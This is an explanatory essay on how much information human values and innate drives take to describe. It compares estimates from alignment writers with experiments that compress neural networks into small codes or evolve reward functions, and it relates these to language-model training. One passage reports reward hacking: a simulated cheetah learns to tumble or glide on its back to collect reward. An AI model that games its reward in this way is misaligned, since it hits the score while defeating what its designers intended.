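Using Byrnes's 50-kilobyte guess for the reward circuitry instead of the whole genome would make the limit much tighter, but that limit would be valid only if no other genes affected values. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* objected to setting aside genes that are "mere biology". Thyroid disorders change people's moods, and people who felt no pain, or who went through adolescence in two days, would probably come to want different things.

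Conditioning on $E$ hides part of the genome's influence, because bodies determine what their owners experience. In a dispute over whether a dog with a human's experiences would have human values, a commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* thought the question hardly made sense, since a dog's brain in a human body would still have different experiences.

For short pointers, the limit would have to apply to $K(V|W)$, which adds a term for everything about her life that her world model doesn't preserve:

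$$K(V \mid W) \lesssim K(G) + K(E, R \mid W)$$

The eyes alone take in about a billion bits per second, and people seem to remember about two of them, so the last term is enormous and the limit is useless.

However, a useless limit is not evidence that values take many bits to describe. A man who was bitten by a dog at age two may still fear dogs after forgetting the bite. The fear takes 28 bits to describe, far fewer than the bite would. Forgotten events make the description of his values long only if they leave many separate effects that can't be predicted from his world model.

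In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes compares people to AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its reward for chess is one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. After training, its judgments of which positions are good contain, by his estimate, millions of bits. If the programmers had reversed the reward, it would have become very good at losing. The comparison illustrates how much a short reward can matter. It is less helpful for $K(V)$, because a person learns partly from a world that her genome didn't generate. AlphaZero learns from games it generates itself, so with unlimited computing time, its code and its random numbers would be enough to recreate all its preferences.

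### A thousand taboos

Imagine a girl whose elders teach her 1,000 taboos. She mustn't whistle after dark, step over a rope or eat the tail of a fish. The taboos follow no pattern, and there are a million possible acts from which the elders could have chosen. Listing the forbidden ones takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

None of these bits come from her genome, which might contribute only a tendency to adopt what trusted adults teach. She remembers the lessons, so her world model has a concept of what her elders forbid. The phrase "avoid what my elders forbid" combines two or three concepts and takes about 50 bits to specify. $K(V)$ is therefore at least 11,400 bits and $K(V|W)$ is about 50.

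At thirty she stops believing in the elders' authority, but she still can't bring herself to whistle after dark. "Avoid what my elders forbid" no longer describes her, because she would ignore a new taboo. An accurate description, "Avoid what my elders forbade when I was a child", is only a few bits longer. $K(V|W)$ therefore hardly changes when she loses her respect for the elders, because a description can be correct without giving the reason for her behaviour.

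Forgetting makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the lessons fade from her memory but each act still feels wrong, like the habits that Millidge expects to persist. Her world model no longer contains the list, so a description of her values must again spell out every taboo. The description also gets longer if she abandons half of the taboos at random, because it must then record whether she kept each of the thousand.

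| The woman's situation | Approximate $K(V \mid W)$ in bits |
|---|---|
| She obeys the elders and remembers the taboos | 50 |
| She rejects the elders, but keeps and remembers all the taboos | 60 |
| She has abandoned half at random and remembers the original list | 1,060 |
| She has abandoned half and forgotten what the elders taught | 6,200 |
| She keeps all the taboos and has forgotten what the elders taught | 11,400 |

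These figures depend on what counts as part of the world model. If the woman knows herself well, $W$ may contain the concept "acts that feel wrong to me" and a complete list of them. Her values would then be a short pointer again, but so would anyone's, however complicated those values were. The claim about pointers is informative only if $W$ leaves out what a person knows about her own values.

The length of the description also depends on what counts as a value. A person might see her taboos as a leftover from childhood and wish she could be rid of them. In an older discussion of whether values are complex, one participant asked why every accident of a person's psychology should count, and gave the example of someone with Tourette syndrome who curses at random. Counting only what a person endorses on reflection would exclude the unwanted taboos and make the description shorter.

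Reflection can also shorten it by changing the values themselves. *Value systematization* describes how people replace a set of beliefs or values with simpler ones that generalise better. The woman might decide that what she cares about is respect for her community, keep the forty taboos that express it, and drop the rest. Her new values would take fewer bits to specify, but they would no longer be the ones she acquired in childhood.

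### How many values does an adult have?

Byrnes lists some of his own likes: a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and "5000 more things like that". Nobody has a separate gene for each of these. Genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river a little more. He guesses that describing all of an adult's likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines, while the reward circuitry would take thousands. This would mean that people have very complex values despite a small innate specification.

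At the 80 bits per line used earlier for the reward circuitry, a million lines come to 10 megabytes and a billion to 10 gigabytes. The higher figure can't be right if the estimates of human memory are even roughly correct, because it is 80 times Landauer's estimate of what people remember in total and more than twice Zheng and Meister's ceiling for a century of learning. In the AlphaZero discussion, Byrnes suggested dozens to hundreds of lines for the reward function and at least "millions of bits" for adult preferences. His numbers vary so much because they are illustrations, not derived from measurements.

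These guesses are closer to $K(V|W)$ than to $K(V)$, because a line such as "likes the Charles River" is useful only to a reader who knows the river. If each like takes 28 bits, 5,000 of them take 17.5 kilobytes. Some would need fewer bits, because a reader with access to Byrnes's world model would find the memory of a kiss at the river and could guess how he feels about the place.

Shard theory predicts a longer description, because the heuristics it describes depend on context. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a person sees a friend smile, and her brain's reward centre responds. This makes the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, more likely in similar situations. After many such events, she has what the theory calls a friendship shard. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells the theory's example of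 a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, to crawl towards it and eventually to keep track of where it might be.

A heuristic that links one concept to one context needs two addresses and a weight, which take 48 bits, so 100,000 heuristics would take 600 kilobytes. A separate weight for every possible pair of a concept and a context would take 8 trillion bits. That is hundreds of times Zheng and Meister's ceiling, so no one could learn them all from experience. Either people have relatively few heuristics, or most of them follow some more general pattern. Millidge thinks shard theory overemphasises behaviour and that the important shards are habits of thought about abstract concepts. If so, one shard might govern many situations, and the total would be smaller.

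Nobody has counted a person's shards or likes, and the estimates here range from 350 bytes for a hundred pointers to 10 megabytes for Byrnes's million lines. The larger figure is only 8% of Landauer's estimate of memory, so it is plausible that $K(V|W)$ is much smaller than $K(W)$ and that any single value is a short pointer. It is much more doubtful that all of a person's values would fit in a few hundred bytes, because she would need to have few exceptions, few context-dependent habits and few tastes that her knowledge can't predict.

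### Complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex may seem to contradict the idea of short pointers. In Arbital's *Complexity of value*, last revised in 2016, he imagines programmers having to write down everything an AI should want, after which the AI acts "without further looking at humans". He claims that the description would have to be long. As one illustration, he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky doubts that a page of code could express this list.

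The list has about forty entries. For a listener who already has the concepts, forty pointers with weights take about 1,100 bits, which easily fit on a page. A machine without those concepts would need an explanation of every entry. Kaj Sotala writes in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) that the complexity of "happiness" is just a special case of the complexity of concepts in general. If so, the bits that explain happiness are mostly part of $K(W)$.

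Yudkowsky's thesis is therefore mainly about $K(V)$. He explicitly leaves aside "meta" solutions, in which an AI learns what people want by studying them. According to *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, nobody disputed that an AI could work out what humans want. An AI could know this and still have some other goal, because the concept and the pointer to it are separate pieces of information.

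Part of the thesis does bear on $K(V|W)$. Yudkowsky imagines trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds something that the earlier answers didn't imply. If $W$ contains the right concept of a happy life, one pointer to it replaces the whole conversation. If $W$ contains only a general concept of pleasure, the description of the values has to include the corrections. Frankena's list has the same gap, since it includes pleasures "of all or certain kinds" without specifying which.

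Yudkowsky also argues that clever attempts to reduce human values to one principle will probably fail, because most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description. This holds for strings chosen at random, but human values come from a process that also produces human knowledge. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that $K(V|W)$ is large.

| Position | $K(V)$ | $K(V \mid W)$ |
|---|---|---|
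| Yudkowsky's complexity thesis | Large | Mostly left aside |
| Wentworth's simple generators | Large, although the generators are simple | No claim |
| Millidge's linguistic pointers | No definite claim | Small, if some error is acceptable |
| Shard theory | Large | Probably large, depending on the number of heuristics |
| Byrnes's guess for adult desires | Large | Millions of bits or more |
| Low-dimensional bottleneck | No claim, since it counts dimensions | No claim, for the same reason |

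Yudkowsky and Millidge could both be right about description length. They disagree more about how much error is acceptable. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, for instance if the missing part included the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

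If values are short pointers, like a phone number of about 33 bits, they could be more fragile than values stored as a long list. Deleting one taboo from a list of a thousand leaves the other 999 intact, but changing one bit in a 20-bit address can make it point to an unrelated concept. If similar concepts have similar addresses, as in a space like Mollica and Piantadosi's, a small error might only turn a love of roses into a love of tulips. Millidge thinks some error is unavoidable, since even two people never have exactly the same concepts.

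## What happens when artificial networks or rewards must fit in a small code?

The genome analogy depends on the assumption that a small inherited code mostly carries drives, while skill and knowledge come from learning. Researchers can test part of this in artificial networks, because they can fix the size of the code and see what a network does before it learns anything. Some of these experiments have produced skilled networks from codes of a few kilobytes. In others, the code contained only a reward function, and each simulated animal had to learn its behaviour from scratch.

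### Generating a network from labels

Most of the numbers that training adjusts in an artificial network are *weights*, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two simple units, also called neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues, who calculated the gap between the genome and the cortex, looked for a short code that could generate a working set of weights. They used a large network to do the task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a small network to stand in for the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large one and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

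Each label is a string of bits representing the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their partners. The network for handwritten digits used ten-bit labels. An input neuron's label encoded the row and column of its pixel, and a middle-layer neuron's label was its number in binary. Running the small network on all 627,200 pairings of input and middle-layer neurons produces the connection weights for the first layer of the large network.

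Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to minimise

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

where $G$ is the code, $E_0(G)$ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, $H(G)$ is the size of the code and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for size. In practice, they chose a size for the small network and minimised the error. The training alternated between the two networks:

1. Train the large network briefly on the task, starting from random weights.
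2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's imperfect copies.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The small network has too few adjustable numbers to store every weight, so each cycle loses any detail that doesn't follow a compact rule. Over many cycles, this favours weights that do the task well and are easy to generate.

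The procedure is not a realistic model of evolution, because it copies what the large network has learned back into the code, and animals can't write their experience into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the shortcut because evolution is slow. Their results show that short codes for these skills exist, but not how easily natural selection could find them.

### Skill before training

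The large network for handwritten digits has 636,010 adjustable numbers, and ordinary training brings it to about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of images. A code of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, generated a network that got 94% right before any training. With a code of 613 numbers, 1,038 times smaller than the network, accuracy was still 79%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Networks that classify colour photographs were harder to compress. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. A network generated from a code 92 times smaller than itself reached 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for the fully trained network.

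Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether the code had captured the arrangement of the weights or only the general spread of large and small ones. They shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, which kept the spread but put the weights in the wrong places. Accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on the arrangement. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster than usual, which suggests that the right spread alone helps learning.

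On CIFAR-10, a network initialized from the code started at 76% accuracy and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network does once it has reached 76%.

A code for one task did not always help with another. The network generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes in Fashion-MNIST somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Using the code for all nine layers worked as well as copying the trained weights directly, although the code was 92 times smaller. When only the first layer was transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the training images with the code, compared with 4.8 with direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers had apparently captured features common to many images, while the last ones were specific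 to the original ten categories.

Shuvaev and colleagues also explain why part of the genome might have evolved to encode skills. In a simple model, an animal's chance of surviving each moment depends on how well it performs, so animals that start out competent are more likely to live long enough to breed. Over several dozen generations, they completely replace animals that have to learn everything. The model leaves out any benefit of a long childhood, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

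### Video games and a simulated cheetah

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. This is closer to how animals learn than training on labelled pictures, so Shuvaev and colleagues repeated their experiment with the video game BeamRider. The network had 3.3 million adjustable numbers. A code 492 times smaller produced a network that, from its first game, played almost as well as a trained one. Performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, where the code has fewer than a thousand numbers. Space Invaders gave similar results.

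BeamRider is a fairly weak test, however, because a network with ordinary training scores only about twice as high as an untrained one.

HalfCheetah is a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged animal earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using force. With random weights, it mostly flails in place. After thousands of attempts, ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or gliding along on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, where a behaviour scores well but isn't what the designers intended.

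The networks generated from a code 4.9 times smaller learned only conventional running. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, these networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than networks that kept their full set of trained weights. Shuvaev and colleagues think the small code discouraged tricks that worked only in the original conditions. The repeated cycles of training and copying may also have contributed, because the comparison networks had only ordinary training. Limiting the code changed how the animal moved, even though the reward was the same for both kinds of network.

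### Wiring rules based on genes and cell types

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a code that is closer to biology. Each neuron is described by how strongly it expresses a few genes, and a second table records how each pair of genes affects the connection between two neurons. The weights are then

$$W = X_{\text{in}}\, O\, X_{\text{out}}^{T}$$

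where $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ list the gene expression of the input and output neurons, and $O$ is the table of interactions. Training changes these tables and never adjusts a weight directly.

Describing a network with genes saved little space at first. A one-layer network for handwritten digits needed nine genes, and 90% as many numbers as the original network, to match the 93% accuracy of ordinary training. The saving became much larger when Barabási and colleagues placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre. Each gene then takes only three numbers per layer, however many neurons there are. In a two-layer network, this code reached over 80% accuracy with about 0.025% of the original numbers.

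But a much less biological code did about as well on the two-layer network. It built the weights by mixing fixed random patterns, and training chose only how to mix them. Much of the 4,000-fold compression may therefore be possible because recognising handwritten digits takes little information, rather than because of anything special about genes.

The same approach can also encode an aptitude for learning. In another experiment, a network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar written characters, took two small training steps, and then had to recognise the characters. Barabási and colleagues trained the wiring rules to generate networks that would do well after those two steps. Networks generated from a code 25 times smaller than a full set of starting weights reached about 89% accuracy, matching a network whose starting weights were freely adjustable. With a code 1,000 times smaller,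 accuracy was still 83%.

A learning algorithm can also follow from a small wiring plan. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, describe the cortex as a few cell types connected by a few repeated blueprints. Their example has 10 areas, 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type in each area. By their formulas, a full table of possible connections takes 100 million bits, while the blueprints and a list of where each applies take 1,000. (The paper prints 10 billion and 2,000, but these don't follow from the numbers it gives.) They then used an evolutionary search to choose the connections between two cell types, keeping whichever wiring let small networks learn best. The search produced a circuit that carries out backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, in which errors at the output determine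 how earlier weights change.

The short wiring plan relied on two cell types, a learning rule and a signal order that Granier and colleagues had already designed so that the right wiring would produce backpropagation. They point to a closely related result by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who used evolutionary search to find connection probabilities between cell types. The search produced networks of spiking neurons with an innate ability to perform basic computations and control movement.

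A small code can sometimes handle harder tasks without growing much. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that receive a stream of ones and zeros and must output whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd number of ones, for every $n$ from 2 up to some maximum $N$. Each increase in $N$ adds a copy of the same module of 20 to 80 neurons. With modules of 80 neurons, each new link between modules has 6,400 weights, so the number of weights to train directly grows with $N$. A small network that generated the links stayed almost the same size as $N$ increased.

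The generated links repeated the same pattern with small variations. Hamidi and colleagues needed two to six basic patterns to rebuild 90% of the structure across modules, compared with more than twenty for directly trained links. With smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better. A short description can specify the many weights behind the skill because each harder version of the task repeats much of the easier one.

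An attempt to use a small code can fail. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) worked with networks in which every connection could have its own rule for changing during an agent's life. They made the connections share a limited number of rules, hoping that this would help the agents adapt to new conditions. The agents performed poorly, apparently because it was hard to learn the rules and decide which connection should use which rule at the same time. Other researchers did reduce the number of rules by merging similar ones, so a short code may exist even when it is difficult to find.

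### Evolving the reward

The idea of inheriting a source of reward and learning the rest dates to at least the early 1990s. In Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), artificial creatures live in a simulated world where natural selection is the only outside feedback. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each creature has an evaluation network, fixed for life, that rates its situation, and an action network that selects its behavior and learns from those ratings. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

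This arrangement resembles the division between innate drives and learned behaviour, except that the creatures also inherited the starting weights of the action network. Evolution could therefore give them useful behaviour from birth as well as a good sense of what to pursue, so the experiment doesn't show that inherited rewards alone are enough.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the best reward to inherit. Let $F$ measure how well an agent's life went by evolution's standard, such as how many offspring it left. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when an agent learns from it across the environments it might be born into:

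$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } R \text{ in } M\big]$$

Here $M$ is an environment and $h$ is the history of the agent's life in it. The best reward need not be fitness itself. Suppose an animal's food is hidden under stones. If only eating is rewarding, a young animal may starve before it discovers where to look. A small reward for turning over stones could help it find food sooner, although turning over a stone has no value in itself.

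Psychologists call motivation *intrinsic* when someone does something for its own sake, and *extrinsic* when they do it for an outside reward. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), maximising expected fitness can produce both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that the two differ only by degree. An animal's reward for turning stones already contains the knowledge that food tends to be underneath. Even a pure reward function can thus store information that would otherwise be part of a skill.

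*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) recounts that Singh, Lewis and Barto, in their earlier work on the idea, found good rewards by exhaustive search. They chose the features a reward could depend on and tried the possible combinations. This is feasible only for reward functions with very short descriptions. There are about a million possible 20-bit reward functions, and testing each one requires at least one simulated lifetime. At 40 bits, there are a million times more. Experimenters therefore had to keep the reward functions small, so the small ones they found are not evidence that drives in nature are small too.

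Later researchers replaced exhaustive search with methods that change and recombine promising rewards, including rewards written as short programs. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let just four inherited numbers evolve. Each simulated animal receives the reward

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,f + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

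where $n$ is how much it has just eaten, $f$ is how forcefully it moves, and the two $s$ terms measure how close the nearest visible prey animal and predator are. Offspring inherit the four weights $w$ with small mutations. They don't inherit any behaviour, so each one starts with a random network and has to learn how to move, find food and escape.

Prey often evolved a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$, which makes the sight of a nearby predator unpleasant. Kanagawa and Doya interpret this as fear. The aversion became stronger when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily. But in two of five runs under the standard conditions, most prey evolved to find predators attractive. These prey were also strongly attracted to one another, which may have protected them by keeping them in groups. In another run, two lineages lived side by side for millions of steps. One formed larger groups,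 while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply.

These four numbers are a nearly pure example of inherited drives, since the animals learn every skill they have. Stored at 32 bits each, a common format, the numbers take 16 bytes. However, the programmers also supplied sensors that distinguish predators from prey. A genome might need far more information to specify such a detector than to specify the weight attached to it, as with Byrnes's rule about precipices.

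*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) extends the search for rewards by using language models to write reward functions as computer programs and training a new agent on each one. The method kept a program only if its own agent scored better on it than random behaviour and at least as well as every other agent in the population. On ten new tasks in a simulated card game, a controller that switched among 15 of these agents did better after 10,000 practice rounds than agents trained from scratch did after 20,000. Short reward programs can evidently produce a varied set of skills, although the language models that wrote them had already learned a great deal about the world.

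An inherited code that starts with only rewards may later include other information. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that mutations could let such information influence how an animal learns. Helpful mutations would spread, and over many generations the animals would come to rely less on explicit rewards. Their genome would then contain both drives and information about how to learn.

### Goals and skills in the same code

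The table gives the sizes of several of these codes, allowing 32 bits for each number.

| Code | Size | What it provides before learning |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward weights (Kanagawa and Doya) | 16 bytes | Drives only |
| Spatial wiring rules (Barabási and colleagues) | 0.6 kB | Over 80% accuracy on handwritten digits |
| Code for BeamRider at 3,500-fold compression (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 4 kB | Play close to a trained network's |
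| Larger code for handwritten digits (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 8 kB | 94% accuracy |
| Code for CIFAR-10 (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 60 kB | 76% accuracy on photographs |
| Human reward circuitry, from Byrnes's guess | 50 kB | Drives only |

These sizes exclude what is needed to read the code, such as the network's layout and the system of labels. The skills are also narrow, and nobody has compressed anything like an adult's knowledge into a few kilobytes. Still, the code for recognising ten kinds of photograph is about as large as Byrnes's guess for all human drives. The 63 megabytes of human DNA that appear to be functional could hold about a thousand codes of that size.

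A limit on the size of the code is therefore a limit on drives and inherited skills together. If a code of $|C|$ bits carries drives $D$ and skills $S$, the chain rule gives

$$K(D) + K(S \mid D) \lesssim |C|$$

for a reader that already has the necessary machinery. A 60-kilobyte code could consist almost entirely of drives, almost entirely of skills, or any mixture of the two. It may not even have separate parts for them. The code for the simulated cheetah makes it run from the start, but it contains no reward for running. That reward was in the simulator, and the code holds only the behaviour that resulted from it.

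Limited space in the genome doesn't explain why evolution leaves so much to learning, either. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that the meanings of all the English words an adult knows take about 1.5 megabytes, which would fit in the genome many times over. But languages change far too quickly for selection to keep up, so an inherited dictionary would soon be as unhelpful as the digit code was for recognising clothes. An inherited code is more useful for problems that stay the same over many generations, especially those an animal may not survive long enough to learn about. For example, a genome could prepare an animal to escape predators by encoding a fear of them, an escape reflex, or both.

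## What in a trained network corresponds to the genome?

In the experiments with small codes, the researchers decided in advance which part would count as the genome. Ordinary training has no such part, and people who compare it with biology have used "genome" to mean different things.

The developer of a language model starts by writing code that sets the network's layout, or *architecture*, and gives it random weights. During *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it further through *fine-tuning*, using example answers and rewards for good answers. Once people are using the network, its weights usually stay fixed, but it can still pick up a pattern from the text it is given, which is called *in-context learning*.

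The genome could correspond to the source code, to the weights that pretraining produces, or to a document describing how the model should behave. Each choice changes what the other parts of the analogy correspond to.

| Genome | Innate drives | Lifetime learning | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training code and reward | The reward | The whole of training | Knowledge in the trained weights |
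| Pretrained weights | Any preferences already in those weights | Fine-tuning or in-context learning | Mostly inherited |
| Written specification | The traits it describes | Fine-tuning based on the document | Knowledge from pretraining |

### The source code

When Byrnes writes about future AI, he has source code in mind as the counterpart to the genome. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he expects the programmers of a brain-like system to have a "reward function slot" in their code, which they can fill with whatever they want. The slot corresponds to the innate drives, and the rest of the code sets up a learner that starts from scratch.

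The code is too small to list the network's weights, just as the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. If the code has 10,000 lines at 80 bits each, it takes up 100 kilobytes. A network with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, two million times as much. Zador gives an example of how much a short rule can specify: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays as well as possible. An architecture can also contain knowledge about the world. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, rely on the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

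But a trained network can contain more information than its short code, because it also learns from the training data, as a person learns from experience. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 300 billion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At four characters per token and one bit of information per character, that is 150 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the genome's capacity. Much of the text in such datasets describes what people want, from advice columns to court judgments, and developers can add more.

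A developer can also revise the reward after seeing what a network has learned, whereas the genome can't change in response to an individual brain. Turner's programmer couldn't refer to the "tree" circuits because training hadn't yet produced them, but a real programmer can pause training, look for those circuits, and write a new reward that uses them. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough to control a brain-like system. Its world model might have millions of entries, each of which could take careful study, and they would keep changing as the system learned. He also expects a company that kept pausing its system to lose to a less careful competitor.

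### How large is a reward?

Some rewards are very short programs. To train a network on arithmetic, a developer can use a line of code that gives one point if the answer matches a stored answer and zero otherwise. The stored answers also take up space, about 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for 10,000 problems whose answers lie between 0 and 999. This kind of reward suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay by Quintin Pope, gives mathematics and board games as examples.

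Tact is harder to check with a short program. Developers can instead train a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between two answers and scores new ones. It may start as a copy of the language model and be just as large. A reward model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, 18 times the capacity of the human genome.

Most of that space may hold general knowledge about language and people. Each human choice adds at most one bit to a description that already includes the starting network, the pairs of answers and the training procedure. A hundred thousand choices therefore add at most 12.5 kilobytes, the same as the list of arithmetic answers. The part that distinguishes the reward model from an ordinary language model could have a short description, despite the model's enormous capacity.

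The same reasoning applies to the network that receives the rewards. Let $N_0$ be the network before this stage and $N_1$ the network afterwards. Let $P$ be the problems it practises on, without their answers, $Z$ the random choices made along the way, and $R$ the reward, including any stored answers. With the training procedure known, and for some constant $c$,

$$K(N_1 \mid N_0, P, Z) \le K(R) + c$$

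The limit on the length of the reward's description has the same form as the genome's limit on values, and it is the closest ordinary training comes to a genomic bottleneck. But it doesn't limit how much the network can change. With enough computation, a short reward can alter every weight and produce a great deal of skill.

The developer doesn't have to keep $R$ small, either. An example answer of 500 words supplies about 3,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail grade supplies at most one. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, can use all this information directly. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together. Evolution, as Zador points out, affects the brain's wiring only through the genome, so it can't adjust synapses directly.

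### Pretrained weights

Zador also thinks that comparing a network's training with an animal's learning is misleading. In his view, an animal gets most of the data that fit it to its environment through evolution, which extracted regularities from its ancestors' lives. A network starts without this inheritance, so its training has to accomplish what evolution and learning together do for an animal. He suggests it would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" to call supervised learning "supervised evolution".

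If pretraining is like evolution, then the pretrained weights are like a genome, and fine-tuning or in-context learning is like a lifetime. A network can then start its lifetime with skills, as a colt is born nearly ready to walk. But the comparison leaves out a bottleneck, since an animal inherits only what fits through its genome. Zador notes that when engineers reuse a network for a new task, they typically pass on all or a large fraction of its connections.

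He suspects this restriction is useful. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than a human's, so the human genome could have evolved to be longer. A small genome may favour wiring rules that work for many tasks, and the visual and auditory parts of the cortex do have quite similar wiring. Engineers who want this benefit have to add a bottleneck themselves, as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

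The proportions of inherited to learned information are also reversed. By the same allowance as before, a million tokens of text in a network's context contain about half a megabyte of information. The 200 gigabytes of weights have 400,000 times that capacity. Even if the weights held only a hundredth of what they could, the network would inherit 4,000 times as much information as it could read in its "lifetime". In humans, the functional part of the genome holds about half as much information as Landauer's estimate of adult memory.

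A pretrained network also doesn't have separate drives. According to Byrnes, language models get most of their abilities from *imitation learning*, in which they learn to write by predicting what people write. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology works the same way. A person who predicts that an angry driver is about to swear doesn't swear as a result, but a language model that predicts a swear word in a story outputs that word. A network can therefore learn to write like a kind person without any reward for kindness.

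Byrnes therefore rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" as a description of the cortex. Zador believes animals inherit far more of their behaviour than Byrnes thinks they do, so the comparison with pretrained weights fits Zador's account of the brain better.

### A written specification

Some AI companies write documents describing the character and conduct they want from a model. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Companies can use such a document in training by having a model write answers that follow it, or grade other answers against it.

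A 20,000-word document has about 120,000 characters. At two bits per character, that is 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, a little less than Byrnes's guess for the human reward circuitry. Both estimates assume that the reader already has the concepts.

The genome has to specify innate drives before the child has learned any concepts. Developers usually introduce a written specification after pretraining, when the network already has a concept of honesty that the document can name. In this respect, the document is more like a list of an adult's values than a genome. If the network already represents each trait as its developer understands it, the document may be little more than a list of pointers to those representations.

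The specification isn't a bottleneck, because the developer can make it longer or add training examples that it doesn't cover. The network was also trained on many other descriptions of good and bad behaviour. If the specification never mentions flattery, the trained model will still have some tendency to flatter or not, which has to come from the rest of its training.

### The genome anchor

Ajeya Cotra used the size of the genome for a different purpose, to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. Her 2020 draft report tried to forecast when people could afford to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she combined six estimates based on biology, including one she called the *genome anchor*. It assumes a network that runs on about as much computation as a human brain but has only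 as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. It also assumes that each piece of training data covers years of experience, because natural selection acts over whole lives. The resulting median was about $10^{33}$ arithmetic operations, and Cotra gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her combined forecast.

She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. Networks at the time did roughly one to a hundred operations per adjustable number at each step, and this one would need to do millions. Her second reason was that the mouse genome is about as long as the human genome. If genome size determined the cost of training, a network that could learn new video games as quickly as people do should have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020, even if it ran on a tenth as much computation as a mouse brain, but nobody had produced one.

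The genome anchor treats the genome as a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each human life as one of many trials. A reader of Cotra's report objected that people learn too, so the genome can't account for all the complexity of an adult brain. He proposed comparing the genome to the settings researchers choose before training, and an adult's synapses to the trained weights. One lifetime then corresponds to a whole training run. He guessed that finding good settings would take 10 to 100 runs.

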